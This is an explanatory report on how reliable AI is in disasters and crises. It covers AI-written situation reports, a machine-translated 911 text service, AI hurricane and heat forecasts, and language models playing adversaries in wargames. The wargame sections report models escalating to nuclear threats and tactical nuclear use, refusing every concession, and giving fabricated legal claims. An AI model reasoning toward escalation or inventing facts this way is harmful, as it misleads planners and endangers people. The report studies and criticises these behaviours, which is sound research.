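A citation can be accurate and still mislead. SmartBook's developers print a sample summary about the missile that hit Dnipro in Ukraine in January 2023, which says, "Nine people were killed, including a 15-year old girl, Kyrylo Tymoshenko". Tymoshenko was a senior official in the Ukrainian president's office who had presumably announced the figure, but the model listed him as a victim. Anyone who knows Ukrainian politics would notice that mistake. The figure of nine is more dangerous because it was accurate when early reports gave it, but the death toll eventually passed 40.

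Old figures are hard to keep out of situation reports because a disaster produces so many of them. After the Beirut explosion in 2020, CrisisFACTS assessors marked 94 facts in the pool for the third day as useful and 154 as lagged, meaning old news. Lagged facts are not necessarily false. The counts show how much old news a reader could face, but not how often any one system reported it, because the pool combines many systems. Putting a date and time beside each casualty figure would at least let a minister see that a number was four days old.

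Repetition also causes false confidence when news outlets copy one another. Suppose a minister thinks it equally likely that a dam has failed or held. An outlet has an 80 percent chance of reporting a failure if the dam has failed and a 20 percent chance if it has held, so one report makes the odds of failure 4 to 1, or 80 percent. Three independent reports would make them 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or more than 98 percent. If the second and third outlets copied the first, the probability is still 80 percent. SmartBook gives its model the five most relevant passages for each question, and all five might be based on one press release. Gangi Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that SmartBook does not verify the claims or rigorously assess how credible the sources are.

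The worst-hit places may send no information, since a flood that destroys a village can also disable its power and phone masts. In Valencia, the ministry's list had no flow reading for the Poyo ravine for more than two hours before the worst reading. Social media posts do not reliably fill such gaps. Belcastro, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Stakeholder Disaster Insights from Social Media Using Large Language Models*, note that location tags are often missing or wrong.

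Software can make gaps in reporting worse by dropping places that few documents mention. When Decostanzi and colleagues ran SmartBook on humanitarian documents, many of its groups contained only two documents, and SmartBook discards such groups. A valley that only two bulletins mentioned could therefore disappear from the report. CrisisFACTS would not have penalised this omission if every system had missed the valley, because its assessors took their list of facts from the systems' output. One simple remedy would be to start from a list of all the towns in the area and name those that nobody has heard from.

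The language a message is written in can also affect how urgent an AI model rates it. Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, asked people and language models to rate the urgency of the same crisis scenarios in different languages. People's ratings stayed consistent across languages, but the models' ratings of a single scenario varied, at times from "Not Urgent" to "Critical". If a system uses such ratings to decide which messages a duty officer sees first, two villages in equal danger could be treated very differently.

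Models also leave out their sources' doubts. Decostanzi and colleagues found answers in which a guess followed an acknowledgment that the sources contained no clear answer. If the next step shortens such an answer, it may keep the guess and cut the acknowledgment. The aid worker's "unconfirmed" could be lost in the same way, which would leave the minister more certain of the figure of 300 than the person who counted.

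The AI Situation Room that Pizzini and colleagues have piloted at the humanitarian organisation iMMAP is meant to prevent this by stating its assumptions, rival interpretations and confidence levels. In the flood example, it might give two interpretations: the toll has risen to 300, or the aid worker counted missing people as dead.

This design is sensible because it states uncertainty explicitly. But the confidence levels help only if they are calibrated, and a model can write "80 percent" whether or not that figure is accurate. The developers say that the pilots made judgements easier to trace, but in their abstract they don't report checking the confidence levels against what happened.

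### Fifty-five languages and no test results

Errors can enter before an AI system starts writing a report. One American city, for example, has added machine translation to its text-to-911 service. The city told residents that they could now text in their native language, and the system is advertised as supporting 55 languages. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026) report in *LLMs in the Real World* that they visited the call centre in September 2025 and learned that the supplier had given staff there no evaluation data. Nobody was measuring whether the tool shortened response times, although the supplier's representative said that was its purpose.

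Two of the visitors' colleagues tried it in their own languages, and both found problems. The Arabic translation handled only Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages, and it had trouble with dialect words and spellings. The Nepali translation recognised only the Devanagari script, but most Nepali speakers in the area text in Latin letters, and the colleague who tested it was not sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard.

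Neither the dispatcher nor the person texting is well placed to notice a translation mistake. The dispatcher sees both the original and the translation but usually can't read the original. The person texting doesn't see the translation or which language the system detected, and nothing tells them that a machine is translating. If a report-writing system then counted that message among the day's calls, it would cite the translation accurately and repeat any mistake in it.

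Court and colleagues show most clearly that the city put the service into use, and told residents that it worked in their language, before its own staff had any figures on how well it worked. The researchers did not count errors, and one visit with two languages can't establish how often the tool fails. One of them works for an organisation that supports immigrants and refugees, and they argue openly for more human interpreters.

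The same centre already offers human interpreters on voice calls, and used them for about 4,000 of its 670,000 calls in 2024. The city should have tested the tool against those interpreters. A translation with errors may still be better than none for someone who can't safely speak, but a caller who could have talked to an interpreter might be worse off texting.

### Has anyone measured the decisions?

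These studies measured citations, missing facts, edits and opinions, but not the decisions people made from an AI-written report. SmartBook's study included two decision-makers with experience on Canadian government boards, but they only explored the tool and gave interviews. They valued quick, digestible summaries and treated the sources as secondary.

The ten intelligence analysts in the same study checked sources closely at first, but less so as they got used to the system. Eight of them considered its information accurate and reliable. The automatic checker's figure of 64.7 percent suggests that close checking would still have found many problems, so their growing trust may not have been justified.

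An experiment with firefighters' radio traffic comes closest to measuring how people use a summary. In *CLEAR-Command*, Doula, Bohlender and colleagues (2025) played real radio exchanges to ten people (the abstract says 13) and asked them to write down the tasks that the commander had assigned. With GPT-4's summaries and task lists on the screen, participants scored about one standard deviation higher than with the radio alone, and their confidence rose by about 1.6 standard deviations. Accuracy and confidence were measured on different scales, so this does not prove that confidence rose more than accuracy.

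A more basic problem with the accuracy score is that GPT-4 both wrote the task lists and graded what the participants wrote down. If it misclassified an order as a routine remark, a participant who copied its list might lose no points. The score also measures how well participants recorded tasks, such as the lieutenant's search of the second floor, rather than how well they decided whether to send anyone there.

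A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could give two groups of emergency managers the same flood scenario, one with an AI-written report and the other with a report by experienced staff, and ask both where to send six helicopters. Hydrologists and rescue planners could score the choices against what each group could have known. The researchers could also plant errors in some of the reports to see which errors change where managers send the helicopters.

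Citation scores probably don't show how much a report's errors affect decisions. If a minister already plans to send every helicopter north, reading that 30 people died instead of 300 would not change that decision. But a report that omits one valley may leave people there waiting another day for rescue, and citation precision does not count omissions.

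## Can AI forecasts of storms, floods and fires be relied on during the event?

Weather forecasts are easier to check than situation reports because the storm's actual path is known within a few days. Hurricane forecasts are checked publicly, so AI hurricane forecasts have a record in live use that AI-written situation reports lack.

### Learning from past weather

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid, starts from an estimate of its current state and solves physical equations to calculate its state a few minutes later. The model repeats this step until it reaches the day being forecast, and the whole process requires a supercomputer.

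A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network, a program whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers. Developers feed it the weather at one moment in the past, compare its prediction with the weather some hours later, and adjust the numbers to reduce the error. They usually train it on data from 1979 onwards in ERA5, a European reconstruction of global weather. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, told Michigan Public (2025) that such models pick up patterns too subtle for a person to extract. Google DeepMind added 45 years of tropical cyclone records to the training data for its cyclone model, according to *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025), from the Florida television station Local 10.

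To make a forecast, the operator gives the network the current state of the atmosphere. The network predicts the state some hours ahead, and that prediction becomes the input for the next step. A new forecast takes minutes on a single graphics processor because the compute-intensive training is already done and each step covers hours (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*).

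Satellites, balloons and aircraft measure only parts of the atmosphere, so forecasting centres combine the readings with a recent forecast from a physical model to estimate the state of the whole atmosphere. Most AI models start their forecasts from this estimate. The ERA5 data used to train them is produced in a similar way, so they depend on physical models for both their training and their starting point. A few newer models forecast directly from observations.

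Speed matters a lot in hurricane forecasting. The Hurricane Center publishes its forecast for 12:00 (universal time) at 15:00, but the main US global model doesn't finish its 12:00 run until about 16:00. Forecasters therefore have to use an older run, shifted to match the storm's current position. A model that runs in minutes could remove this delay. But in 2025, output from some AI systems did not reliably arrive in time for forecasters to use it, according to *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026).

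A single run of a forecast model predicts one outcome without giving its probability, so forecasters use an ensemble, a set of many runs that differ slightly. If 16 of 64 runs predict hurricane-force winds in a town, the forecast probability is 25 percent. In an ensemble from a physics-based model, each run starts from a slightly different state. Ensembles from AI models can vary in other ways too. DeepMind's GenCast generates each run from different random noise, while its FGN model varies the model itself by combining four separately trained networks and perturbing each of them.

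Averaging an ensemble's runs can hide the choice a leader faces. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) shows that the European physical ensemble split into separate clusters of possible storm positions a few days ahead of Typhoon Bualoi in 2025. The average of two clusters can lie between them, over a stretch of coast where few runs place the storm.

### The 2025 hurricane season

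The strongest live test of a learned model comes from the Hurricane Center's verification of the 2025 Atlantic season. It compares all the models on the same set of forecasts, 193 made 12 hours ahead and 59 made five days ahead. Track error is the distance between the forecast and actual positions of the storm's centre. The baseline is a simple formula based on the storm's recent behaviour and how past storms behaved.

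Average track error, in nautical miles:

| Lead time | Official forecast | DeepMind | European physical model | US global physical model | US hurricane model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 20.4 | 19.6 | 22.4 | 26.8 | 27.4 | 41.0 |
| 24 hours | 31.1 | 26.4 | 37.8 | 46.0 | 45.1 | 88.8 |
| 48 hours | 49.2 | 41.4 | 65.2 | 78.9 | 71.9 | 191.0 |
| 72 hours | 81.4 | 66.5 | 102.7 | 128.6 | 107.1 | 293.5 |
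| 96 hours | 113.9 | 111.7 | 126.2 | 221.3 | 145.3 | 377.2 |
| 120 hours | 168.5 | 173.1 | 174.5 | 362.3 | 180.2 | 428.8 |

Average intensity error, meaning the error in the storm's maximum sustained wind, in knots:

| Lead time | Official forecast | DeepMind | European physical model | US global physical model | US hurricane model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 6.1 | 7.1 | 9.2 | 8.2 | 7.2 | 8.4 |
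| 24 hours | 9.3 | 9.4 | 14.8 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 13.7 |
| 48 hours | 13.1 | 12.3 | 24.3 | 20.2 | 15.5 | 22.9 |
| 72 hours | 14.6 | 14.6 | 29.6 | 25.8 | 16.2 | 31.0 |
| 96 hours | 17.2 | 17.3 | 32.2 | 30.5 | 20.6 | 35.0 |
| 120 hours | 20.4 | 21.9 | 35.3 | 32.2 | 21.8 | 37.3 |

DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks more accurately than every physical model in the table at every lead time, and more accurately than the official forecast at every lead time except five days. At three days, its average track error was 18 percent smaller than the official forecast's. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones. The European physical model did worse than the baseline on intensity for the first two days, so physical models can also forecast wind speed poorly.

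The Hurricane Center issues hurricane watches about 48 hours before it expects tropical-storm-force winds to arrive. At that lead time, the model's forecast track was on average about 8 nautical miles (14 km) closer to the storm's actual path than the official forecast. That difference would not change the evacuation decision for most towns. The gain is respectable for one new model, but forecasters had already cut track errors at one to three days by about 75 percent over the previous two decades.

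In 2025 the Hurricane Center used AI models in live operations for the first time. Its forecasters could draw on the DeepMind model when making the official forecast, so the two forecasts are also not independent. The DeepMind entry is the average of an ensemble, so the tables test its central forecast but not its probabilities. They also leave out the season's first two storms, because the model was not yet available.

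The Hurricane Center issues a new forecast for each storm every six hours, so the five-day results include many forecasts of the same few long-lived storms. In the eastern Pacific, the five-day ranking was reversed, with an average error of 87 nautical miles for DeepMind and 112 for the official forecast. But the official forecast predicted intensity better there at every lead time.

Emergency managers fear storms that strengthen abruptly the most. Forecasters call it rapid intensification when a storm's maximum wind rises by at least 30 knots in 24 hours, which happened 23 times in the Atlantic in 2025. From 2023 to 2025, official forecasts caught more episodes of rapid intensification than the models did. DeepMind released its cyclone model only in June 2025, so this comparison provides little evidence of how well that model predicts them.

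Track results for 2026 are stronger so far, but they cover only about half the season. Up to 6 September, DeepMind's model beat the official track forecast by as much as 30 percent five days ahead across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Its intensity errors were again about the same as the official ones. These are Franklin's figures, published in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

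DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Kauaʻi in September 2026, but its forecasts jumped back and forth from one run to the next. The official forecast moved steadily east, and Franklin thought it settled on the right track sooner. Forecasters deliberately give up a little accuracy for this steadiness. A mayor who orders an evacuation at six in the morning and gets a reassuring run at noon has to decide whether to reverse the order, and may trust the next forecast less. A leader should look at several successive runs, or at the official forecast, before treating a shift as a trend.

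### Good on average, wrong about the worst

A model can have excellent average scores and still do badly in the storms that matter most, because those storms make up little of the data. Tropical cyclones cover only about 0.5 percent of the points on a global climate grid. If a new model cut errors by 10 percent everywhere else but doubled them inside cyclones, its average error would be 0.995 × 0.9 + 0.005 × 2 ≈ 0.91 times the old model's, so it would look 9 percent better.

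The training method can also make models understate extremes. Many earlier models were trained to minimise the squared error of a single forecast, which favours forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 34 or 42 degrees, and the record is 40. A forecast of 38 is off by 4 degrees either way, so its expected squared error is 16. A forecast of 42 is right half the time and off by 8 degrees the other half, so its expected squared error is 32. The model therefore scores best by forecasting 38, a temperature that won't occur and is below the record. An ensemble with half its runs at 42 would show a 50 percent chance of a new record.

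*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known negative result. The three AI models it tested underestimated how often local records for heat, cold and wind were broken, and by how much. Their errors grew with the margin by which a record was broken, and the European Centre's high-resolution physical model did better. Each AI model gave a single forecast rather than a range of possible outcomes. The team proposes adding simulated extremes to the training data and combining AI models with physical ones, among other remedies, according to Zhang's institute, KIT (2026).

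AI ensembles do much better on heat. Wessel and colleagues compared two of them, GenCast and FGN, with the European Centre's physical ensemble over land in 2022. They counted how often a record temperature was higher than every run in the ensemble, so that a forecaster would have had no warning of it. The physical ensemble missed 39 to 45 percent of records in this way, depending on lead time, while FGN missed 9 to 17 percent. A standard statistical correction cut the physical ensemble's misses to 9 to 16 percent, although the AI models still scored better on broader measures.

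Those percentages come from comparing the forecasts with the European Centre's own analysis of the weather. When the forecasts were compared with thermometer readings at 5,778 weather stations, 50 to 52 percent of records were higher than every AI run, and 62 to 63 percent were higher than every run of the physical ensemble. Some of these misses are unavoidable, because a station can be hotter than the surrounding grid square and record days are chosen because they turned out hottest. But an official who plans for the hottest run in an AI ensemble can expect about half of new station records to exceed it.

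The evidence is less clear for weather far beyond the record. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles on increasingly extreme thresholds and found that their lead over the physical ensemble on heat generally grew. But the most extreme threshold had only 28 cases, some of which may belong to the same heatwave. Much of the lead came from days when no such heat occurred, because the AI models had given it a lower probability. On the 28 cases when it did occur, FGN, one of the AI ensembles, did about 18 percent worse than the physical ensemble two days ahead. Results for wind were mixed.

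Whether misses or false alarms matter more depends on the decision. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which again compared single forecasts, found that the AI models erred mostly by missing extremes and the physical model mostly by raising false alarms, so which did better depended on the scoring rule. One rule, which generally favoured the AI models, can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. In the evacuation example, where leaving means a loss of 10 units and being caught by the storm a loss of 100, a miss adds 90 units to the mayor's losses and a false alarm adds 10. She would therefore weight a miss nine times as heavily as a false alarm, and might prefer the physical model even though it scored worse under that rule.

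Biegert and colleagues also traced the differences mainly to calibration. The AI models were good at telling dangerous days from ordinary ones, but the values they forecast for the dangerous days were too mild. A forecasting centre can use past results to correct a consistent error like this, provided the next extreme event resembles the ones in those results.

AI models also forecast a cyclone's position better than its strength. Chalumeau and colleagues ran AI ensembles on 178 past storms from around the world. For about 90 percent of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score, FGN gave more probability to the storm's actual position than the physical ensemble did. But it underestimated peak winds, and the spread of its runs was not well calibrated. Part of the cause may be that its training data, ERA5, understates the strongest winds in cyclones, so even a model that learned it perfectly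 would underestimate them. Because the test included only storms that happened, it can't show how often the ensembles predict hurricanes that never form.

Wessel and colleagues consider it an open question whether AI models can forecast cyclones and extreme rain beyond the historical record. The 2025 Atlantic season had three Category 5 hurricanes, the strongest class, but decades of cyclone records contain other storms of that class, so the season doesn't show how models handle a storm stronger than any in their training data. Wessel and colleagues describe a more direct test, in which researchers remove extreme events from the training data, retrain the model and check whether it can still forecast them. Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues have done this kind of work on severe cyclones. Chalumeau and colleagues cite that study among those that found substantial shortcomings and raised the concern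 that learned models do well only in conditions that were common in their training data.

An emergency manager can rely on AI weather models for a hurricane's track and, with more care, for record heat. For peak winds, the official forecast or a model built for hurricanes is safer than a global AI ensemble.

### Floods and fires

The evidence on floods is more limited, partly because a flood forecast adds steps to a weather forecast. The forecast has to place the rain in the right valley, and a second model has to turn that rain into river flow. Record rain like Valencia's could take both steps outside the range in which they were validated.

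Google's claim of seven days' warning for river floods means little without a false alarm rate, because a system that warned every town every day would also give seven days' warning of every flood. Suppose a valley floods on one day in 1,000, and a model catches 90 percent of floods but raises a false alarm on 1 percent of dry days. Over 1,000 days it would give, on average, 0.9 correct warnings and about 10 false ones, so only about one warning in 12, or 8 percent, would be right. In the evacuation example, leaving is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is above 10 percent, so the mayor should send someone to check the river before ordering an evacuation.

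Lead times can also differ widely along a single river, as they did between Hunt and Kerrville in the Texas flood, so an average can be wrong for both towns.

Wind is the most worrying input to wildfire forecasts because it drives the flames and AI ensembles forecast extreme wind less consistently than heat. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' test, FGN's ten-day forecasts gave winds well beyond the local record more than five times the probability that their actual frequency justified. A fire chief who moved crews on every such forecast would often move them unnecessarily. The test used a coarse grid and didn't capture gusts, which can push a fire across a road in minutes. Fire forecasts also depend on how dry the vegetation is and what the crews do, so even a perfect wind forecast would leave considerable uncertainty.

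### Why these forecasts can earn trust

The National Hurricane Center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, each with positions and wind speeds for up to eight lead times. Forecasters can see how far off each forecast was within five days. With this many forecasts to check, a model is unlikely to perform well over several seasons by luck alone.

The National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* page also provides the errors of individual Atlantic forecasts back to 1970, so anyone can compare a new model with them. The center has also published its large intensity errors for Hurricane Humberto as the storm rapidly strengthened in 2025.

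Forecasters then use past errors to set the stated uncertainty. The forecast "cone" on hurricane maps consists of circles large enough to contain two-thirds of the official track errors of the previous five years. For 2026 the Atlantic circle has a radius of 95 nautical miles at three days and 200 at five days. The range is credible because its width is based on past errors rather than anyone's confidence, but a town just outside the cone can still be hit, since about one storm centre in three falls outside a given circle. An AI ensemble could be as credible if forecasters published how often the events it gave a 25 percent chance actually happened.

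### Adding people to the simulation

An evacuation simulation may start from an accurate hurricane track forecast, but it also has to predict how many people will leave, when they will set off and which roads they will take. These predictions can change the result even when the storm forecast stays the same. Suppose officials order the evacuation of an area with 50,000 cars, and its roads can carry 2,000 cars an hour. Clearing the area takes 25 hours if everyone leaves and 15 if 40 percent stay at home. If everyone leaves and 30,000 cars from neighbouring districts join them without having been told to leave, it takes 40 hours, longer than the 36 hours' notice that a hurricane warning gives.

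Evacuation planners have no equivalent of ERA5, the global dataset of past weather. A city may evacuate once in ten years, and by the next time it may have new roads and new residents, while some longtime residents may remember the last evacuation as a false alarm. Planners can't check a traffic model's evacuation forecasts against hundreds of real outcomes each season, so the model could be badly wrong for years before anyone noticed.

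Unlike hurricanes, people also react to forecasts. If officials publish a simulation that shows the coast road jammed at noon, many drivers may leave at dawn and the jam may never form. Researchers would then struggle to tell whether the simulation was wrong or had worked as a warning. Planners can use traffic counts to check how many cars a road carries in an hour. It is much harder to check how many people will leave, and in this example that number determines whether 36 hours is enough.

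## Can a language model simulate how adversaries and the public will act?

Evacuation planners have few past evacuations to learn from, and military planners have no past wars between nuclear powers. Military planners have long made up for this lack of experience with wargames, in which people play governments or commanders responding to an invented crisis. A typical analytical wargame for the US government costs from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, according to *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS. A language model can play any of the roles far more cheaply, and can play the same crisis hundreds of times.

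### Building an adversary

In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University had ChatGPT play Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes how the institute built the game.

It began with a role. The prompt told ChatGPT to act as a Russian state apparatus under Vladimir Putin and the Security Council, and gave each institution a weight, with Putin's circle counting most. It also penalised moves that risked NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval or unrest at home. The scenario text then described the crisis: Russia had anchored a drilling platform, with a naval escort, in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. In each of five turns ChatGPT produced one national decision, which could combine several actions, while the attachés had thirty minutes to agree on a response. A gamemaster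 introduced new developments and checked ChatGPT's moves for obvious errors. (Wolfe gives the length of the crisis as 24 hours in one place and 24 hours per turn in another.)

When Norway tried to board the platform, ChatGPT's simulated response was to block the approach with armed coast guard ships, protest at the UN, ban exports of Arctic crude oil, release staged footage and send covert underwater vehicles. The attachés disagreed about whether to press on or hold back.

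A different set-up could have made the simulated Russia act differently, since the choice of role alone changes a model's answers a good deal. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models 76 crisis scenarios, changing only the country the models were advising. On average, the models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10 percent when they advised the United States. Some of that gap may be realistic, since countries have different nuclear doctrines, but the test can't show how much.

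Instructions that a planner might add to make a simulation more cautious can make it more aggressive. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) added a president's priorities to the briefing for a simulated US team: protect American lives, limit damage to the fleet and avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 then fired on Chinese vessels more often, possibly because it put more weight on protecting the fleet, which ranked above avoiding escalation.

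The language a model reasons in can change its decision. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had models advise a nuclear-armed country in a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of 30 runs in English and in none in Japanese. With the text still in English, the rate rose to 93 percent when Touchent told the model to write out its reasoning in English, but was 37 percent when he told it to reason in Japanese. Four other models launched in at least 83 percent of runs in either language, so users can't rely on Japanese as a safeguard.

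The list of permitted moves limits what a simulation can show. Jensen and colleagues asked models arms-control questions that allowed only two answers, to cooperate or not. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of the questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 cases and each time proposed cooperating on conditions. A minister who saw only the original answers would have concluded that the other side was refusing to negotiate, when it was willing to cooperate if its conditions were met.

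In a wargame, referees decide which moves are allowed. In the Arctic game, ChatGPT offered Poland better terms on liquefied gas that Russia doesn't sell to Poland. It also justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" by citing a maritime safety convention that doesn't provide for one. The Latvian attaché caught the second mistake during play. In a real crisis, staff could easily prepare a legal reply to a claim that the actual adversary would never make.

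Running a simulation again is the simplest way to check for a fluke result, but it is easy to skip, and the George Mason team played its game once. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 percent the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a simulated adversary threatens a nuclear strike in one run out of five on average, staff who run the simulation once will probably miss the threat, and staff who run it five times will still miss it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

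### The same crisis with human players

Lamparth and colleagues made the most careful comparison of language models with people. They recruited 214 national security experts, formed them into 48 teams and gave them a simulated crisis near the Taiwan Strait, in which a US carrier group faces a crowd of Chinese maritime militia boats. The teams first recommended a response and set rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. They then learned that the president had used the weapon and that it had misfired, killing or injuring militia members, and they planned what to do next. Three versions of ChatGPT played the same game, each simulating a whole team's discussion.

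The game offered 21 actions. For 16 of them, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them. The newer models matched people less well, with 10 such actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. These counts slightly overstate the similarity, because with only 48 human teams a real difference can go undetected. They also treat all actions as equally important. GPT-3.5 had the best score even though it was the most confrontational of the three models and the most likely to fire on Chinese vessels.

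GPT-3.5 could also have misled a planner about the effect of training. In its games, the teams' choices depended on how well the crew had been trained on the weapon, but training had no detectable effect on the experts' choices. All three models correctly showed that teams responded differently to a China that wanted to escalate than to one that wanted to keep the status quo.

Lamparth and colleagues criticize the simulated discussions for their "farcical harmony", with little of the argument that real teams have. When the researchers described every player as a pacifist, or every player as an aggressive sociopath, the teams' choices did not differ significantly. A simulation like that can't show a leader what would change if a hardliner replaced a moderate on the other side.

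These models are now old. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer ones in four simulations that US universities had run with MBA students. The students represented governments, companies and aid organisations, and in each round chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. The researchers counted how often a model picked the same action as the students.

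| Model | Agreement in round 1 | Agreement in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Choosing at random among three to six options would match the students' choices 17 to 33 percent of the time, so the models may have done little better than guessing in the second round.

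Solopova and colleagues think the models start from similar default ideas and drift apart as the crisis develops. That may be so, but part of the drop in agreement probably occurred because their simulation of a US wildfire, where models and students agreed most, had only one round. Its six organisations made three choices each, which accounts for the difference between the 63 choices in round 1 and the 45 in round 2. If Gemini had matched the students on all 18 wildfire choices, its first-round agreement on the other three crises would have been only about 36 percent, close to its 33 percent in round 2. For Mistral, the same assumption still leaves a fall from 27 to 16 percent, so the wildfire's absence from round 2 can't explain the whole drop.

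The students were not experts either. If a model's choices differ from those of an MBA student playing China, the difference doesn't show which choices are closer to what the Chinese government would do.

In the George Mason game, four Russia specialists and the attachés judged the AI adversary. They recognised its tactics of applying pressure just below the threshold of open conflict and justifying military moves in legal or humanitarian terms. But the specialists found it too rational. It never made a direct nuclear threat, attempted private contact between heads of state or reacted disproportionately. It once proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment that served no obvious Russian purpose. Some participants thought it kept up the pressure regardless of what NATO did.

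Wolfe attributes the restraint partly to the prompt's penalty for escalation and partly to the consensus-style reasoning that language models learn from their training texts. Replaying the game without the penalty could have tested the first explanation. Wolfe also concludes that ChatGPT forced the attachés to make the kind of hard choices that a human team would have, but no human team played Russia, so this conclusion rests on the participants' impressions.

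### Nuclear threats and nuclear use

Other researchers have found the opposite problem, that their simulated leaders escalate too readily. This finding predates language models. Lamparth and colleagues cite early US military attempts to replace human players with computer models, which led to more "rational" play but also to more use of nuclear weapons.

Rivera and colleagues ran the first widely cited version with language models in 2024. According to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, one of five models of the time, such as GPT-4 or Claude 2, played all eight invented nations in each simulation. Most models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern. Some began arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

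The best-known results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), which had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved simultaneously, and their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

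Both sides made nuclear signals, including alerts, posturing and demonstrations, in 95 percent of the games. At least one side went on to use tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons, also in 95 percent. Threats of a strategic strike against the other side's homeland came up in 76 percent. All-out strategic nuclear war occurred three times. None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

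"95 percent of games" is easy to misread because a game counts even if a nuclear weapon goes off only once. Payne's games lasted nearly 16 turns on average, or about 31 choices between the two players. If each choice had an independent 10 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, 96 percent of games would include at least one. Still, at least 268 of the models' roughly 650 choices, or about two in five, were at the nuclear level, counting signals and threats.

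Payne added accidents to represent miscommunication and technical failure. With a small probability, the game replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one. Two of the three strategic wars resulted from these accidents, which prompted a sceptical post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*. The objection is partly fair, because accidents in the game could only make things worse, whereas in a real crisis a garbled order might also prevent a strike. But GPT-5.2 had already chosen a campaign of multiple tactical nuclear strikes in one of the two cases and a final nuclear warning in the other, so the accident rule doesn't explain how the models came to be one step away from strategic war.

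The wording of the scenarios probably explains more. One scenario included a warning to the rising power that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude repeated the warning when it justified escalating. Deadlines seem to have mattered even more. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its win rate rose from zero without a deadline to 75 percent with one. Payne acknowledges that he built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from the effect of the rest of the story.

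No one seems to have published a rerun of Payne's game with newer models. The closest test is by Jensen and colleagues at CSIS and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. Their eight models include Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are newer than Payne's versions. Each model chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent. These results look far less escalatory than Payne's, but the test was very different, because the models answered single multiple-choice questions and faced no opponent who could retaliate.

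GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 nuclear studies, which gives a rough idea of how much the design matters.

| Set-up | What the researchers counted | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues: one multiple-choice question | Answers choosing nuclear use | Under 2% |
| Payne: long game, no deadline | Games with tactical nuclear use by the model | 17% |
| Payne: game with a deadline | Games with tactical nuclear use by the model | 100% |
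| Touchent: board game, no retaliation possible, in English | Runs ending in a nuclear launch | 100% |

The rows count different things, so they don't measure a single tendency, but they make it hard to call GPT-5.2 restrained or aggressive in general. Anyone who quotes one of these figures to a leader should describe the game it came from. Developers have since replaced the models in all three studies, and the exact percentages will become outdated sooner than the finding that results depend on the game's design.

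### What wargames are for

Panda and Reddie (2026), who both study nuclear crises, object to wargames without people in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. They consider Payne's work thoughtful and more careful than the headlines about it. But they argue that wargames exist to bring out human judgement, including which intelligence a player ignores, how a team talks itself into a decision, and how players later explain their choices. They say a game between language models produces data about the models, and that treating it as evidence about how people would fight a nuclear war is a "category error".

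Panda and Reddie also suggest why the models escalate. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on being believed. Officials express their doubts in private, so those doubts don't reach the training data. Panda and Reddie present this explanation as plausible but unproven. It fits Payne's games better than the Arctic game, in which a model presumably trained on much of the same literature never threatened a nuclear strike.

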